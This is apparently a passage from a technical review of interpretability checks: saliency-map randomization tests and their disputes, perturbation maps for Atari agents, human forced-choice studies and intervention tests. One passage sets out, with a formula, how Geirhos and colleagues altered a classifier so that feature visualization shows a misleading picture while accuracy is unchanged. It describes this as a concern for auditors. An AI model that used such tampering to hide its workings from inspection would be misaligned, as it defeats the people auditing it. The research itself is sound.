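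Gradient and Grad-CAM maps clearly changed in these tests, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Rupprecht and colleagues used guided backpropagation to decide which pixels their game-screen generator should reproduce most carefully. This weighting may still have preserved small objects such as the ball, but it is weaker evidence that the agent depended on them.

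For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs. This invented example shows why, with two black background pixels and two white pixels from a handwritten digit:

| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, learned weights | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
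| Gradient, random weights | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Product, learned weights | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Product, random weights | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

Both products rank the pixels in the same order if the signs are ignored, so their rank correlation is 1, but it is −1 if the signs are kept. Over a large image, the signs agree about as often as they disagree, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The maps still showed the outline of a bird because the method multiplies by the image. Drawing positive and negative values in different colours makes the change in signs easier to see.

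### Disputes over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a trained network and a random one can produce matching maps even when the visualization method works. If an image contains a single digit on a black background, the correct map marks the digit, and a random network may produce the same map because there is nothing else to mark. They therefore designed tasks whose images contain more than one object that a map could mark. In one, they added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation marked the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. The evidence is example maps, not similarity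 scores, but it shows that a method can fail the comparison with a random network on one task and pass it on another.

Atari screens have the same problem as the digits, since many show a few bright objects on a plain background. A fairer test for an agent includes something conspicuous that doesn't matter, such as the second, unrewarded ball in Beylier and colleagues' version of Pong.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches A and B of the two maps:

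SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the second factor and the whole index are close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that did not use the network and just produced random noise would get an excellent score. The same effect improves the scores of noisy gradient maps.

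Their other objection is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can depend on it, and an accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Connections that skip layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a classifier with such connections, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too. When they covered parts of the image and measured the change in the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did better than gradient maps. They advise against choosing or rejecting a method based on randomization alone.

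Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which also appear in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise. The other avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel and measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula:

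score = ( ξ_random − ξ_trained ) / ξ_trained

where ξ is the complexity of a map, such as how widely it spreads importance over the pixels. If the complexity rises from 6 to 9, the score is 0.5. A method that always draws noise gets a score near zero, because its maps are equally complex with learned and random weights.

Researchers still use the original test, with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the cascading version to 565 images but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains networks that model the Earth system, uses five sets of random weights and also compares the maps with the raw input. That comparison is useful because, if the trained and random maps resemble each other and both closely follow the input, the input probably accounts for the resemblance.

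### Randomizing a DQN or a video network

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports the cascading test for DQNs trained on four games, with 1,000 states per game. The researchers tested five methods that alter the screen and measure the effect on the agent. To check that unrelated maps would score low, they also compared pairs of randomly generated maps, and the average similarity was below 0.04.

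Most of the maps depended on the learned weights. The exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, whose maps changed little when only the output layer's weights were random. Covering the spots in black instead of blurring them hardly helped. Measuring the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output weights.

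The researchers attribute this to the sum over actions, which picks up any general disturbance. A short calculation supports them. Suppose blurring changes the last hidden layer by Δh. The Q-values then change by WΔh, where W contains the output weights. If these are random and independent, with variance σ² and an average of zero, the expected squared change over n actions is

E ‖WΔh‖² = nσ² ‖Δh‖²

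This depends only on the size of Δh, so the map is bright wherever blurring changes the hidden layer, even if the change doesn't affect the choice of action.

The same researchers ran an insertion test like the one for STEP, uncovering a fully covered screen 84 pixels at a time. On Ms. Pac-Man with a black cover, occlusion maps scored 3.08 for the Q-value, while randomly ordered pixels scored 0.53. With random noise as the cover, the occlusion maps scored 0.54 and the random order 0.85. These maps were made with black squares. Maps made with grey squares scored 2.98 under noise, but only about the same as the random order under black. A map may therefore be a good guide to how the agent responds to one kind of change and a poor guide to how it responds to another.

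To run the randomization test on a video network, an experimenter can randomize the layers in the same order and compare both the map in each frame and the curve of total importance over time. The location of the bright areas may depend on the learned weights even if their timing comes from the clip. Recording the class scores at each stage also helps. If the scores barely change, as with ResNet-34, a map that stays similar does not mean the visualization method failed the test.

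### Comparing generated inputs with real ones

Randomizing the weights can show that a generated image depends on training, but the network may still process that image differently from real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone could exploit this difference. They altered a classifier so that its "feather" output unit responded normally to photographs but produced a different picture under activation maximization.

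The alteration uses a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a generated one. This is an easy distinction, since activation maximization starts from noise. Let F be the original feather unit, D a unit for doughnuts and k a large constant. The new output A is

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Suppose k is 100, F is 8 and D is 3. For a photograph, E is 1 and the first term is zero, so A equals F, the feather unit's response of 8. During activation maximization, E is 0 and the second term is zero, so A equals D and the search produces an image of a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to the whole output layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

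They also did it without a classifier, by adding filters that stayed at zero for every training image but switched on at the much higher activations the search reaches. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change. They say this kind of tampering may rarely be plausible, but it matters to an auditor who receives a network from a company that wants to hide something.

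Their measurements on an unaltered network matter more for ordinary use. They generated images for the output units of Inception-V1, the classifier also known as GoogLeNet. At each layer, they correlated the activations from the generated image with those from photographs of the same class, then placed the result on a scale:

similarity = ( r_generated − r_different ) / ( r_same − r_different )

Here r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, if these were 0.5 and 0.2, a generated image that correlated at 0.26 with real photographs of its class would have a similarity of (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.2. The actual values were close to zero in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so in those layers a generated cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs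 of aeroplanes were. The similarity rose in the last third, as expected near the output that the search was maximizing.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that generated images don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their measurement shows that generated images excite the output units by an unusual route. But a generated image could still contain something that a unit responds to in photographs, such as fur, in an arrangement that no photograph has. They tested one visualization method on the output layer of one network, so units in hidden layers need a separate test.

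They also ask what anyone can infer about a unit from the inputs that excite it most and least. Take two units that each receive two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g have a maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and a minimum of 0 when both are black, so perfect activation maximization gives the same pictures for f and g. When only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Someone who had only the pictures could do no better than guess 0.5, halfway between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the pictures guarantees a better guess for neural networks in general, or even for functions that always rise with their inputs. A better guess is guaranteed for a straight line with a single input, because two points determine the line.

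This result covers the worst case. Real units may be more predictable, and an experimenter who also looks at moderate responses has more information than the proof assumes. But it means the picture alone can't justify a claim about ordinary inputs. They recommend using generated images to explore and not to confirm, and always showing dataset examples beside them.

The same similarity scale works for video, with clips of the same action in place of photographs. LEAPS already pushes the generated clip's average activations toward those of a real clip, so the comparison should use other clips of the action and compare activations at individual positions and moments instead of averages. An agent's states have no classes, but the experimenter can rank them by the target of the search. If the search maximized the gap between two Q-values, the 1% of visited states with the largest gap can replace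 the same-class photographs, and randomly chosen states can replace the other photographs.

### Asking people to predict the response

A picture that passes these checks may still be of little use to a viewer. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were either generated or natural, with the natural ones intended as the simple baseline.

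*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different place covered, and chose the one that would still excite the channel more. The experiment involved 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers.

| Reference images | Choosing a photograph, 10 people | Choosing a photograph, 23 people | Choosing a covered version |
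|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 82% | 72% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 91% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested | 60% |

Generated images helped in both tasks, but not noticeably more than natural ones did. In the first task, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references, and experts did no better than other participants. In the second, people were right 60% of the time without any references, and simple rules, such as choosing the version that leaves the main object visible, were right up to 63% of the time. The generated images therefore added only about 7 of the 17 points above chance.

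Borowski and colleagues discuss the possible objection that natural references have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. They reply that people mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural inputs. But their test photographs came from the extremes of each channel's responses, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be for ordinary images. Both studies also tested only the method from *Feature Visualization*, and other methods might do better.

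More recent studies have tested newer methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a prediction task in which 191 people saw images from the older method, images from two versions of a newer one called MACO, or no images. It lists no group that saw natural references. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its images were easier to understand than those from other visualization methods in a study with 58 participants. Better results than an older generator are encouraging, but they don't show that a method beats natural examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still cites the 2021 result and Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test as reasons to doubt generated images.

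### A forced-choice test for clips and game states

The first task is easy to adapt. For a video network, participants see several generated clips and choose which of two new clips excites the unit more. For a DQN, they see generated states and choose which of two visited states has the larger gap between Q(left) and the value of the best alternative action. A second group sees real clips or visited states instead of generated ones, and a third group sees no examples.

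Suppose that people with generated references answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%. This is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. But the generated references are worth the trouble only if they do better than real ones:

| Correct with real references | Advantage of real over generated | 95% interval for the advantage |
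|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 15 points | 4 to 26 points |
| 75 of 100 | 5 points | −7 to 17 points |
| 60 of 100 | −10 points | −23 to 3 points |

In the first row, real references are better. The other two rows are inconclusive, including the last, where generated references did better by 10 points. With accuracies of 70% and 75%, each group would need a little over 600 answers for the interval to exclude zero. These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. If five people each give 20 answers about the same few units, the real uncertainty is larger.

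To test whether a generated clip conveys movement, the experimenter can include questions that pair the clip with a reversed copy. Both contain the same frames, so participants have to judge the direction of movement. For a DQN, the two states in each pair should have similar highest Q-values. Otherwise participants might choose the state with more points nearby without understanding the network's choice of action.

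### Predictions, interventions and whole episodes

To test whether a unit or an object affects the output, the experimenter has to write down a prediction and then change the unit or object. The prediction should name what will be changed, the quantity to measure, the direction and size of the expected effect, and a control. For a Breakout agent, the prediction might be that removing the ball will change the chosen action in at least 50 of 100 states, while removing an equally large part of the wall will change it in fewer than 10. If removing the ball changes the action in 12 states and removing part of the wall changes it in 11, the explanation has failed, even if the heat map follows the ball perfectly.

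Claims stated less precisely than this can fail when tested, as Atrey and colleagues' game interventions showed. For a hidden unit, the equivalent test is to predict which kinds of failure will increase and which won't, then edit the weights, as was done with a CoinRun agent. The control should be a random edit of about the same size, because random changes to Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent often redirected it, as targeted changes did.

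Changing an action in one frame may not affect the outcome of the game. A Pong paddle can move up instead of down while the ball is far away and still get back in time. An edit that has only a small effect on each action can still ruin the game a hundred steps later. The experimenter should therefore let the agent play whole episodes and record both the share of changed actions and the total reward. Comparing actions requires running both versions of the agent on the same states, because the two games diverge after the first different move.

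Starting each pair of episodes, one with the edit and one without, from the same random seed reduces the noise in the reward comparison. If the edit lowers the reward by 6 points on average over 25 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10/√25 = 2 and the 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 points. A video network is evaluated on the whole test set instead of on episodes, with accuracy reported for each class so that an effect on one class, such as juggling, doesn't disappear in the average.

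### How far researchers have applied the checks

For some of these checks, there are good examples on video networks or agents. For others, the closest studies answer a slightly different question:

| Check | Video networks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No well-known result; insertion and timing tests of STEP don't cover it | Five perturbation methods on four DQNs |
| Generated against real inputs | A second network's recognition of LEAPS clips | Scores of agents playing on reconstructed frames |
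| Human prediction | No well-known result; Li and Li judged their clips by eye | Studies of saliency maps, such as the chess puzzles, but no well-known test of generated states |
| Intervention | Frozen, shuffled and reversed clips | Changed games, hidden activations and weights |
| Whole episodes or test sets | Accuracy on altered clips | Rewards with recoloured bricks; failures on 10,000 CoinRun levels |

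Interventions are the best-tested part, particularly for agents, because an experimenter can change one object in a game and continue playing. Generated clips and game states have the least evidence behind them. The image studies give little reason to assume that these help people more than real examples do, so anyone who publishes them should at least show the strongest real clips or visited states beside them.
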